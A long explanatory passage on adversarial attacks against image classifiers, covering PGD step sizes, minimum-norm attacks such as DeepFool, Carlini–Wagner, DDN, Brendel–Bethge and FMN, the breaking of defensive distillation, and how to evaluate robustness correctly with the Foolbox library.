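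Steps that are too long cause a different problem. Before clipping, each step of an L∞ attack changes a pixel value by exactly α or not at all. If the best value lies between two reachable values, the search jumps back and forth across it. Each step depends only on the current image, so a search that returns to an earlier image repeats the same cycle until it runs out of steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this behaviour to end such runs early without weakening the attack.

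Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. A step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. The 2ε step, which moves every pixel value to one of its limits, was best mainly on models with gradient masking. Since no fixed size suited all models, they developed Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size.

With a reasonable step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of 20-step attacks, with a step size of ε/4, on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the loss levelled off before the last step. The ordinary network usually gave a wrong label after the first update, and PGD with three starts per image left none of the 10,000 test images correctly labelled. On a network trained on PGD examples at the same budget, some images were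 mislabelled early and others stayed correctly labelled for many steps. An evaluator therefore learns little from a weak network about whether the attack had enough steps.

A flat loss curve shows only that this search has stopped improving. Croce and Hein saw runs with a fixed step size level off at a lower loss than a better search could reach, no matter how many of the 1,000 steps remained, and they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. But for difficult models, *Stop Walking in Circles!* suggests allowing thousands of iterations before trusting the estimate. Published settings therefore vary widely. At a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 for their hardest attack, while the 2025 attack on vision encoders used 500 steps of 1.2/255.

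Every step requires a new gradient, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps times the number of starts. Mądry and colleagues' hardest MNIST test, with 100 steps and 20 starts, requires up to 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM requires one.

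## How is the smallest noise that changes the label found?

PGD keeps the noise within its budget by clipping or shrinking it. The minimum-norm problem instead requires the classifier to give a wrong label, and no simple formula moves an image to the nearest point where it does. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) gives this as the reason the closest adversarial example is harder to find than the worst one in a fixed region. The label also has no useful gradient, because it stays the same under most small changes and then switches all at once.

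An attacker can get around this by running a fixed-budget attack with different values of ε and keeping the smallest one that works. Carlini and Wagner did this with the basic iterative method, as a baseline for their own L∞ attack. With randomly chosen target classes, the baseline's noise averaged 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.16 and 0.013 for their attack. Those are good results for such a simple approach, but it requires a new search for every value of ε.

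Any attack gives only an upper bound on the length of the smallest noise. If a search finds noise of length 0.9 that changes the label, the smallest could still be 0.5, in a direction the search never tried. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks with proofs, which can establish a lower bound by showing that no noise below a certain size changes the label. Proofs are much harder to carry out on real networks. An attack that often fails gives a bound too loose to be useful, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

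### L-BFGS: a penalty in place of the condition

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a term in the function to be minimised. For a target label t, they solved

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)
subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The first term penalises large noise, the second penalises labels other than t, and the weight c sets the balance between them. They solved the problem for a given c with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They chose a version that keeps each variable within fixed limits, so the pixel values stay valid.

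They then had to search for the right c. In this formula c multiplies the size of the noise, so if c is too large, the noise stays too small to change the label, and if c is too small, the label changes but the noise is larger than necessary. The closest adversarial example therefore comes from the largest c that still produces the label t, although the paper describes a search for the smallest.

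This procedure gives an approximate answer. The answer would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minimum apart from the lowest point), but the loss of a neural network is not. The procedure is also slow because each value of c requires a full optimisation.

### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, no search is necessary. The classifier computes a score f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and chooses the class by the sign of the score. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the shortest way to a flat surface is straight towards it:

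δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

The length of this noise is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, so the squared length of w is 3,072 × 0.0004, or about 1.229, and ‖w‖₂ is about 1.109. For an image with a score of 1.0, the L2 distance to the boundary is 1.0/1.109, or about 0.90. Each pixel value moves by 0.02/1.229, which is about 0.0163, or roughly 4/255. FGSM gives the same noise when its budget is just enough to bring the score to zero, but only because all the weights have the same size.

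*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the formula to neural networks. At each step, the algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image, using the gradient in place of w, and moves the image to the boundary of this linear approximation. The real boundary is curved, so the image usually lands a little off it, and the algorithm repeats the step until the label changes. It then multiplies the total noise by 1.02 to push the image slightly past the boundary. In the linear example, one step brings the score to zero and the extra 2% brings it to −0.02.

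With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class and steps towards the nearest. The estimate is the gap between the current class's logit and the other class's logit, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The cat photograph had logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship". If the gradient difference has length 2 for "dog" and 5 for "ship", the estimated distances are 1.0/2 = 0.5 and 1.9/5 = 0.38, so DeepFool steps towards "ship", even though "dog" has the second-highest logit.

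Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the length of the noise as a fraction of the length of the image. On LeNet, a small MNIST network, the average was 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for FGSM. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and L-BFGS more than 4 seconds. FGSM was at a disadvantage because it used a single ε for the whole test set, chosen to mislabel 90% of the images, and is designed for the L∞ norm. DeepFool is greedy, meaning it takes whichever step looks shortest at each point, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to reach the smallest noise.

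### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method and tested which penalty works best. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),
where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ).

The function f is the gap between the strongest other logit and the target's logit. With κ = 0, f is zero once the target has the highest logit, and the attack then only minimizes the size of the noise. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake but requires more noise.

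To keep pixel values valid, the attack doesn't optimise δ directly. It introduces a new variable wᵢ for each pixel value and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 for any wᵢ. This allowed Carlini and Wagner to use Adam, a form of gradient descent that cannot enforce such limits itself. The alternatives are to clip the image after every step, which interferes with optimisers that use information from earlier steps, or to clip it inside the function f, which can leave the search stuck on a flat spot.

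Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalty functions on MNIST, each with all three ways of handling the limits. The choice of penalty mattered more than the way of handling the limits, which made little difference for the best penalties. With random targets, cross-entropy produced noise about 25% longer on average than the logit difference. A penalty based on the target's probability succeeded in only 55% of cases. They explain that this probability hardly responds to small changes near the original image and then rises steeply. A constant c large enough to get the search moving, about a million on average, is far too large later, when the search should also keep the noise small.

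Even with the logit difference, the attack needs a suitable c. In a test on MNIST, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the noise was larger than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value it tries.

The L∞ version needed a further modification because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel value. Its gradient reduces that change and ignores another that is almost as large, so the search alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by a tenth each time all the changes are below it.

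The noise can be so small that rounding pixel values to whole brightness steps removes its effect. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting the attack as a success. If rounding changed the label back, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on CIFAR-10, their L2 attack needed average noise of 0.17 for the easiest wrong class, and DeepFool needed 0.85. Rony and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same network design and found a much smaller gap, with 0.154 for the L2 attack and 0.180 for DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used the one in Foolbox, so the two studies' results may differ because of the code and not the method.

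### The defeat of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to test defensive distillation, a well-regarded defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that the defence cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

The defence trains two networks of the same design. The first trains with a modified softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities, also at temperature T. After training, the second network runs with T set back to 1.

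Training divided the logits by T, so the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The gradient then rounds to zero, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 200, so L-BFGS and DeepFool stalled. Larger logits alone do not move adversarial examples any further from the original image, although Papernot and colleagues had attributed the distilled network's robustness to its smaller gradients, which they reported had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰.

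Carlini and Wagner (2016) were the first to break defensive distillation, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified the saliency-map attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) designed in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* to change as few pixels as possible. The original attack succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. The modified attack produced the chosen label in 96.4% of cases, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of cases and changed 45 pixels.

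Their three new attacks use the logits instead of the probabilities, so they needed no such repair. All three succeeded on every image tested. The table shows the average noise they needed when the target classes were chosen at random.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
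| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ noise needed to change the label grew by about 80%. Even so, the L∞ noise was only 0.023, which is less than six brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work against distilled networks.

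### DDN: adjusting the length as the search runs

The search over c makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for each MNIST digit and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵. The largest is about 65,000 times the smallest, so no single setting suits all images. The attack computed about 54,000 gradients on MNIST and took more than 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

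Their alternative, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty. The gradient determines only the direction of the noise, and a separate rule sets its length ε:

```
δ = 0,  ε = 1
repeat K times:
    g = input gradient of the loss at x + δ
    if the classifier mislabels x + δ:
        ε = (1 − γ) · ε                 # try shorter noise
    else:
        ε = (1 + γ) · ε                 # allow longer noise
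    δ = δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂                # change direction
    δ = ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂                    # set the length to ε
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x           # valid pixels
return the shortest δ that changed the label
```

This is close to PGD in the L2 norm, with a budget that changes at every step. The loss is cross-entropy, but dividing the gradient by its length removes the enormous differences in scale that make cross-entropy awkward in a penalty method. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05, which allows the noise's length to fall from 1 to about 0.006 in 100 steps, short enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one brightness step in one pixel value, if one exists. Near the boundary, the length alternately rises and falls by 5%, a net reduction of 0.25% every two steps, so the search becomes finer as it closes in.

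With 100 gradients per image, the noise DDN found on MNIST had an average length of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the full Carlini–Wagner search. DDN's noise was slightly shorter on CIFAR-10 (0.150 against 0.154) and clearly shorter on ImageNet (0.38 against 0.47). DDN took less than ten minutes for the 1,000 ImageNet photographs, though it failed on 0.4% of them.

Rony and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's estimated accuracy was 93.1% with DeepFool, 73.0% with Carlini–Wagner and 69.9% with DDN. The estimate fell to 67.3% when they kept the smallest noise from the three attacks for each image. Using DeepFool alone would have overestimated the accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

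### Brendel–Bethge: starting from the wrong side

All the attacks so far start at or near the original image, where the gradient may be close to zero or misleading. The attack that Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) present in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original. In their experiments, this was the nearest such image in the data. The attack uses a binary search of at most ten steps to find the boundary on the straight line between the two images, then follows the boundary towards the original. The idea comes from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's labels, whereas the newer attack uses gradients to determine which way the boundary runs.

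Let x′ be the current image, m(x′) the correct logit minus the strongest wrong logit, and g the gradient of m. Since m is zero on the boundary, each step s solves a small problem of its own:

minimise ‖x − x′ − s‖
subject to m(x′) + g₁s₁ + … + gₙsₙ = 0, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and valid pixel values.

The attack moves as close to the original image as it can while staying on the estimated boundary and within a short distance r of the current image. It needs this limit because the linear estimate of the boundary is only reliable near the current image. The limit is the only setting that needs tuning, and making it 100 times larger or smaller than the best value worsened the results by less than 15%.

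Brendel and colleagues compared the L∞ version with PGD on 1,000 images per network. They tuned both attacks extensively, repeated each run five times, and chose budgets at which the best attack would leave accuracy near 50%. The table gives the percentage of images each network still labelled correctly.

| Network | L∞ budget | PGD | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 0.33 | 60.1 | 49.1 |
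| MNIST, trained with a provable defence | 0.15 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.1 | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | 0.03 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, logit pairing | 0.0015 | 53.3 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.0006 | 51.0 | 37.0 |

The Brendel–Bethge attack's advantage over PGD ranges from nothing to 14 percentage points. It is largest on the undefended ResNet-50, at a budget of about 0.15 brightness steps, which is too small a change to store in an ordinary image file. That row therefore tests how precisely the attacks search and is weak evidence about practical risk. The MNIST results in the first row matter more because they test a leading defence at close to its design budget. Some of the gain may also come from the loss function, since PGD used cross-entropy and the Brendel–Bethge attack used the logit difference.

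### Fast Minimum-Norm

The Brendel–Bethge attack must start from a wrongly labelled image and solve a small optimisation problem at every step. DDN has neither requirement but works only in the L2 norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, combined the advantages of both in an attack called Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which works in all four norms.

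Like DDN, FMN updates the size limit ε and the noise δ separately. Until it has found an adversarial example, it estimates how far away the boundary is and sets

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m‖_q.

The fraction is DeepFool's distance to the boundary for a general norm. The gradient's length is measured in L2 for L2 noise, in L1 for L∞ noise, and in L∞ for L1 noise. In the linear example with 3,072 weights, the first estimates, 0.90 in the L2 norm and 0.0163 in the L∞ norm, are exact.

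Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it adjusts ε by a rule like DDN's. If the classifier mislabels the current image, FMN shrinks ε by a fraction γ and caps it at the size of the best noise found so far. If the label is correct, FMN increases ε by the same fraction. γ falls towards zero during the run, so ε gradually stops changing. After adjusting ε, FMN updates the noise with a gradient step that increases the lead of the wrong class, then projects the noise back within ε.

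DDN stretches or shrinks the noise to length ε at every step, while FMN only shrinks noise that exceeds ε. According to Pintor and colleagues, forcing the length to equal ε causes problems in other norms because it stops the search from exploring the area around the current image. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, starts with no size limit.

FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps to come within 10% of its final result. Its advantage was clearest in the L1 norm. In L2 and L∞ it was about as good as the best existing attacks, and Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that flat or noisy gradients around the original image can make it less effective. They also compared it with PGD at fixed noise budgets on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 queries per image. On a ResNet-18 network, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images at an L2 budget of 0.15, and PGD on 61.7%. In L∞, at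 a budget of 0.0004, the figures were 55.2% and 51.0%. PGD has to be run again for each new budget, while a single FMN run gives the success rate at every budget.

Three of these papers report L2 results on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, each using 1,000 test images. The table shows the median length of the noise that each attack found.

| Comparison by | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge | FMN |
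|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rony and colleagues | 2.11 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Brendel and colleagues | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 | – |
| Pintor and colleagues | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.34 | 1.23 |

The true median can be no higher than the lowest figure, apart from differences between the samples of images. The Carlini–Wagner column also shows how much an upper bound depends on the number of steps allowed. Rony and colleagues allowed nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, while Pintor and colleagues allowed nine values with 250 steps each and got noise twice as long.

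### Noise in only a few pixels

The smallest noise for the linear classifier also depends on the norm. Each unit of change lowers the score by 0.02, so bringing it from 1.0 to zero takes a total change, or L1 size, of 50, however the attacker distributes it. The noise with the smallest L2 length spreads this change over all 3,072 values. If the values start near 0.5, the attacker could instead push 100 of them to black or white. This sparse noise leaves 97% of the values unchanged, but its L2 length is 5, more than five times as long as the spread-out noise.

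In a neural network, the effect of each pixel depends on the others, so the attacker must work out which ones to change. The L1 norm gives the optimiser some guidance because it shrinks steadily as any change shrinks. The L0 norm counts a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 1, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Minimising the L0 norm is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

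The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues avoids this by choosing pixels greedily. It computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel value. For each pair of pixels, it sums these derivatives to get α, the effect of brightening both pixels on the target class, and β, the combined effect on all other classes. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ. It then sets both pixels fully on or off, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. On MNIST, it stops after changing 112 of the 784 pixels, even if it has not succeeded.

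Papernot and colleagues produced the chosen label in 97.10% of attempts on an MNIST network, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32. But the number of pixel pairs to search grows with the square of the number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner estimated that a single step of the attack on an ImageNet photograph would require about 2³⁶ operations, and they counted the attack as failing on ImageNet.

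Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack, multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f to estimate how much that change helped, and permanently restores the least useful pixel to its original value. It repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. On MNIST, with random targets, it changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 56.

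Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth function that an optimiser can use:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds 0.09 and a change of zero adds nothing. The attack, also called σ-zero, minimises this sum, divided by n, plus a loss that is zero when the label is wrong and at least 1 when it is right. The loss therefore dominates until the label is wrong, after which only the sum is left to minimise, so the attack doesn't need to search over c.

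When Cinà, Villani and colleagues tested the smooth count without the rest of the method, every pixel value changed slightly. σ-zero therefore resets changes smaller than a threshold τ to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the label is wrong to remove more changes, and falls while the label is right.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L∞ noise, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of the 3,072 values, while FMN changed 26. The Brendel–Bethge attack changed 16 when given a wrongly labelled starting image. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the medians were 5 for σ-zero, 12 for FMN and 7 for Brendel–Bethge. Brendel–Bethge took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. Noise this sparse can still be easy to see, because the L0 norm doesn't limit how much each value changes.

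## How does Foolbox generate adversarial images?

Foolbox contains most of the attacks described so far, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, DDN, Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge and Fast Minimum-Norm. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen released the library in June 2017.

Rauber and colleagues defined a classifier's robustness as the average size, over many images, of the smallest noise that changes the label. Because any single attack can miss the smallest noise, they recommended running as many attacks as possible on each image and keeping the smallest noise found. This was hard in 2017. Most published attacks had no available code, or had code for only one deep learning framework (software, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, for building and training networks). When an attack had two implementations, they often differed in so many details that their results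 weren't comparable.

### Model, criterion, distance and attack

Foolbox needs four things to produce an adversarial example: a model, a criterion for success, a measure of distance and an attack.

In Foolbox, the model is a wrapper around the user's network. An attack passes images to the wrapper and gets logits back, so the same attack code works whatever the network's architecture. The wrapper also stores the lowest and highest valid pixel values (the bounds) and any preprocessing the network expects. Foolbox has wrappers for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, and one for any Python function that works on NumPy arrays. The NumPy wrapper supplies no gradients, so it works only with black-box attacks.

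The criterion defines which images count as adversarial. The 2017 version of Foolbox had five criteria, including untargeted and targeted misclassification. Its top-k criterion requires the correct class to drop out of the k most likely classes. For the earlier cat photograph, noise that puts "dog" first and "cat" second would satisfy the untargeted criterion but not the top-2 criterion. Foolbox later added a criterion that requires some wrong class to exceed a chosen probability, which suits the attacker Biggio and Roli had in mind, who wants the classifier to make a mistake with high confidence. Version 3 provides only the untargeted and targeted criteria, but users can write others.

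In the first version of Foolbox, the user chose the distance measure separately from the attack, and the library divided all distances by the range of valid pixel values. In version 3, each attack has its own norm, so PGD is split into two attacks, `L2PGD` and `LinfPGD`.

Foolbox has two families of attacks, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. According to its developer guide, *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, a fixed-budget attack runs once for every budget on the user's list, while a minimum-norm attack runs only once, and Foolbox then compares the size of its noise with each budget. With 13 budgets, 40 steps of PGD, a fixed-budget attack, therefore require 520 gradients per image, while 100 steps of DDN, a minimum-norm attack, require 100.

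### The ResNet-18 example

Foolbox's official example runs PGD on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. The version below is shorter and uses four budgets instead of 13.

```python
import eagerpy as ep
import foolbox as fb
import torchvision.models as models

# 1. the network and its wrapper
net = models.resnet18(pretrained=True).eval()
mean, std = [0.485, 0.456, 0.406], [0.229, 0.224, 0.225]
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1),
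                         preprocessing={"mean": mean, "std": std, "axis": -3})

# 2. images and clean accuracy
images, labels = ep.astensors(*fb.samples(fmodel, dataset="imagenet", batchsize=16))
print("clean accuracy:", fb.accuracy(fmodel, images, labels))

# 3. the attack
budgets = [0.0, 0.001, 0.01, 8/255]
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD()
raw, clipped, success = attack(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=budgets)

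# 4. robust accuracy at each budget
robust = 1 - success.float32().mean(axis=-1)
print("robust accuracy:", robust.numpy())
```

The first line of part 1 loads a trained ResNet-18, and `eval()` switches it from training to normal use. (Newer versions of torchvision, the package that supplies the network, use `weights="IMAGENET1K_V1"` in place of `pretrained=True`.) This network was trained on normalised images, so the next line gives the mean and standard deviation for red, green and blue. The `axis` setting of −3 means that the colour channels are third from the end, because PyTorch stores a batch as images × channels × height × width.

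`PyTorchModel` then builds the wrapper. With bounds of 0 and 1, the user and the attack both work on the 0–1 scale, and the wrapper normalises each image before passing it to the network. Backpropagation also goes through the normalisation, so the input gradient is with respect to the original pixel values, and a budget of 8/255 means 8 brightness steps.

In part 2, `samples` loads 16 images and their correct labels from a small set that comes with Foolbox. The function `ep.astensors` converts them to a format that works the same way in every framework. This is optional, but part 4 depends on it. `accuracy` gives the share of images that the network labels correctly. Each of the 16 images counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the example demonstrates the method but is too small to measure ResNet-18 well. For a real test, the user would load hundreds or thousands of images from the test set.

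Part 3 creates the attack with its default settings and runs it at each budget. The labels take the place of a criterion here, because Foolbox treats plain labels as a request for an untargeted attack. The call returns three results:

- `raw` holds the images exactly as the attack produced them, in one batch per budget.
- `clipped` holds the same images after Foolbox has reduced any noise that exceeds the budget.
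- `success` is a table of true and false values with a row for each budget and a column for each image, here 4 by 16. A value is true if the image meets the criterion within the budget.

The clipped images are the ones to display or save. The classifier may still label some of them correctly, according to *Foolbox Attacks*, the documentation of a package that builds on Foolbox.

Part 4 averages each row of `success` to get the attack's success rate at each budget, then subtracts it from 1 to get robust accuracy. If the attack succeeds on 12 of the 16 images at some budget, robust accuracy is 25%. Images that the network already mislabels count as successes, so they lower robust accuracy at every budget, as the definition requires. At a budget of zero, the attack can't change the images, so robust accuracy should equal clean accuracy. A difference would suggest a mistake in the set-up.

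The official example ends with a check worth copying. It passes the clipped images through the network again, recalculates the accuracy, and prints the largest change to each image so the user can compare it with the budget. The budgets go up to 1.0, which lets the noise replace the whole picture, so a working attack should leave no correct labels at that budget.

### Targets, restarts and several attacks at once

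For a targeted attack, the user passes a criterion in place of the labels. In ImageNet's numbering, class 207 is the golden retriever.

```python
targets = ep.full_like(labels, 207)
goal = fb.criteria.TargetedMisclassification(targets)
raw, clipped, success = attack(fmodel, images, goal, epsilons=budgets)
```

The flags now show which images the network labels "golden retriever". One minus their average is no longer robust accuracy, because an image can lose its correct label without being labeled "golden retriever". PGD accepts targets only in release 3.3.0 and later.

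Foolbox's PGD attack runs once per image, from a random starting point. Calling `repeat(10)` on an attack returns a version that runs ten times and keeps the best result for each image.

The same idea works for a set of different attacks. At each budget, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it:

```python
import numpy as np

attacks = [
    fb.attacks.LinfPGD(steps=100).repeat(5),
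    fb.attacks.LinfDeepFoolAttack(),
    fb.attacks.LInfFMNAttack(),
]
flags = [a(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=budgets)[2].numpy() for a in attacks]
robust = 1 - np.any(flags, axis=0).mean(axis=-1)
```

Suppose that, out of ten images, PGD changes the labels of images 1 to 6 and DeepFool changes those of images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 40% under PGD and 50% under DeepFool, but only images 9 and 10 keep their labels under both attacks, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%. Taking the lower of the two accuracies would give 40% instead. All the attacks on the list must use the same norm, because otherwise the budgets in different rows would not be comparable.

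To follow the 2017 recommendation more literally, the user can run several minimum-norm attacks, measure the noise in the raw images they produce, and keep the smallest successful noise for each input image. A median is then more practical than the average in the original definition. Version 2 recorded a failed attack as an infinite distance, according to Foolbox's *FAQ*, and a single infinite value makes the average infinite.

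### Attacks and their default settings

Foolbox's documentation for version 3 lists more than 40 attacks, counting each norm separately. About a quarter of them just add random noise of a given size. The table lists the main attacks. An attack that needs only predicted labels can run on a black-box model.

| Attack | Access needed | Norm | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LinfFastGradientAttack` (FGSM) | Gradients | L∞ | One step, no random start |
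| `LinfBasicIterativeAttack` | Gradients | L∞ | 10 steps of ε/5, no random start |
| `LinfPGD` | Gradients | L∞ | 40 steps of ε/30, random start |
| `L2PGD` | Gradients | L2 | 50 steps of ε/40, random start |
| `L2DeepFoolAttack`, `LinfDeepFoolAttack` | Gradients | L2, L∞ | Up to 50 steps, 10 most likely classes |
| `L2CarliniWagnerAttack` | Gradients | L2 | 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each |
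| `EADAttack` | Gradients | Mix of L1 and L2 | 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each |
| `DDNAttack` | Gradients | L2 | 100 steps, γ = 0.05 |
| Fast Minimum-Norm, four versions | Gradients | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | 100 steps, γ = 0.05 at first |
| Brendel–Bethge, four versions | Gradients | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Up to 1,000 steps |
| `BoundaryAttack` | Labels only | L2 | Up to 25,000 steps |
| `L2RepeatedAdditiveGaussianNoiseAttack` | Labels only | L2 | 100 random draws |

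Foolbox's own examples use the `LinfPGD` attack, which by default takes 40 steps of ε/30. Together, these steps can move a pixel value by at most 40/30, or about 1.33, times ε, which is less than the 2ε that a random start may require. The documentation gives the step size, as a fraction of ε, as 0.01/0.3, the ratio from the 40-step MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues. Foolbox applies this default to every data set and value of ε.

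If the gradient for a pixel value is always positive, the best change to that value is +ε. The change reaches this limit if its random start is above −ε/3. A third of the time, the start is lower and the steps end before the change reaches +ε. On average, the final change is 8/9 of ε.

For the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, this shortfall can decide whether an image with a score of 1.0 keeps its label. At a budget of 4.5/255, FGSM lowers the score by 1.08 and changes the label, while default PGD lowers it by about 0.96 and fails. More random starts hardly help, because with thousands of pixel values the average shortfall is nearly the same every time. Using 60 steps would fix this by covering the full 2ε, and so would a larger step size. With `LinfPGD(rel_stepsize=0.25)`, each step is ε/4, the size that Croce and Hein most often found best, and 40 steps can cover 10ε.

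`L2PGD` is similarly limited, since its 50 steps of ε/40 add up to 1.25ε. The basic iterative method starts from the original image and can travel 2ε, so it can always reach the ε boundary. On a real network the gradients change sign and the effect is harder to predict, but an evaluator can test for it by doubling the number of steps. If accuracy drops noticeably, the default number of steps was too small.

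PGD in Foolbox also uses cross-entropy, so the earlier warning about very confident classifiers applies to it too. DeepFool uses logits by default, but users can switch to cross-entropy.

Defaults also change between releases. Foolbox 3.0.2 ran DDN for 10 steps by default, and Foolbox now uses 100. DDN starts with noise of length 1 and shortens it by at most 5% per step, so 10 steps can't bring it much below 0.60. Rony and colleagues found noise with an average length of 0.15 for a CIFAR-10 network. A user who ran DDN on that network with the old default could have concluded that it was about four times as robust as it was.

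### Common errors

Most mistakes with Foolbox come from a wrapper that doesn't match the network or the images. Some cause obvious failures, but the more dangerous ones make a classifier look more robust than it is.

The bounds have to match the scale of the images. In Foolbox's *Examples*, PyTorch models use bounds of 0 and 1, while Keras models use 0 and 255. If the images run from 0 to 255 and the bounds are 0 and 1, current releases stop with an error, because they check that every input lies within the bounds. The check can't catch the opposite mistake, because images from 0 to 1 also lie within bounds of 0 and 255. The attack then runs, but it can raise pixel values above 1, which is white on the images' scale. Some of its outputs can't be displayed as images, and the attack looks stronger than it is.

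Moving code from an older version can cause the opposite error, a budget that is far too small. Versions 1 and 2 scaled the budget to the bounds, so ε = 0.03 meant 3% of the range, or 7.65 brightness steps, whether pixel values went up to 1 or 255. Version 3 measures the budget in the same units as the images. With bounds of 0 and 255, ε = 0.03 now allows a change of only 0.03 brightness steps, so accuracy will hardly fall and the network will seem almost perfectly robust. The wrapper's `transform_bounds` method avoids this by creating a version of the model that accepts images with values from 0 to 1.

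Another frequent error is normalising twice, which happens if the user normalises the images and also gives the wrapper a `preprocessing` setting, or if the network already contains a normalisation layer. A mid-grey red value of 0.5 should become 0.07, but a second normalisation turns it into −1.83, close to the −2.12 that represents black. The network then receives dark, distorted images and its clean accuracy drops, which is why the example prints clean accuracy before it runs any attack.

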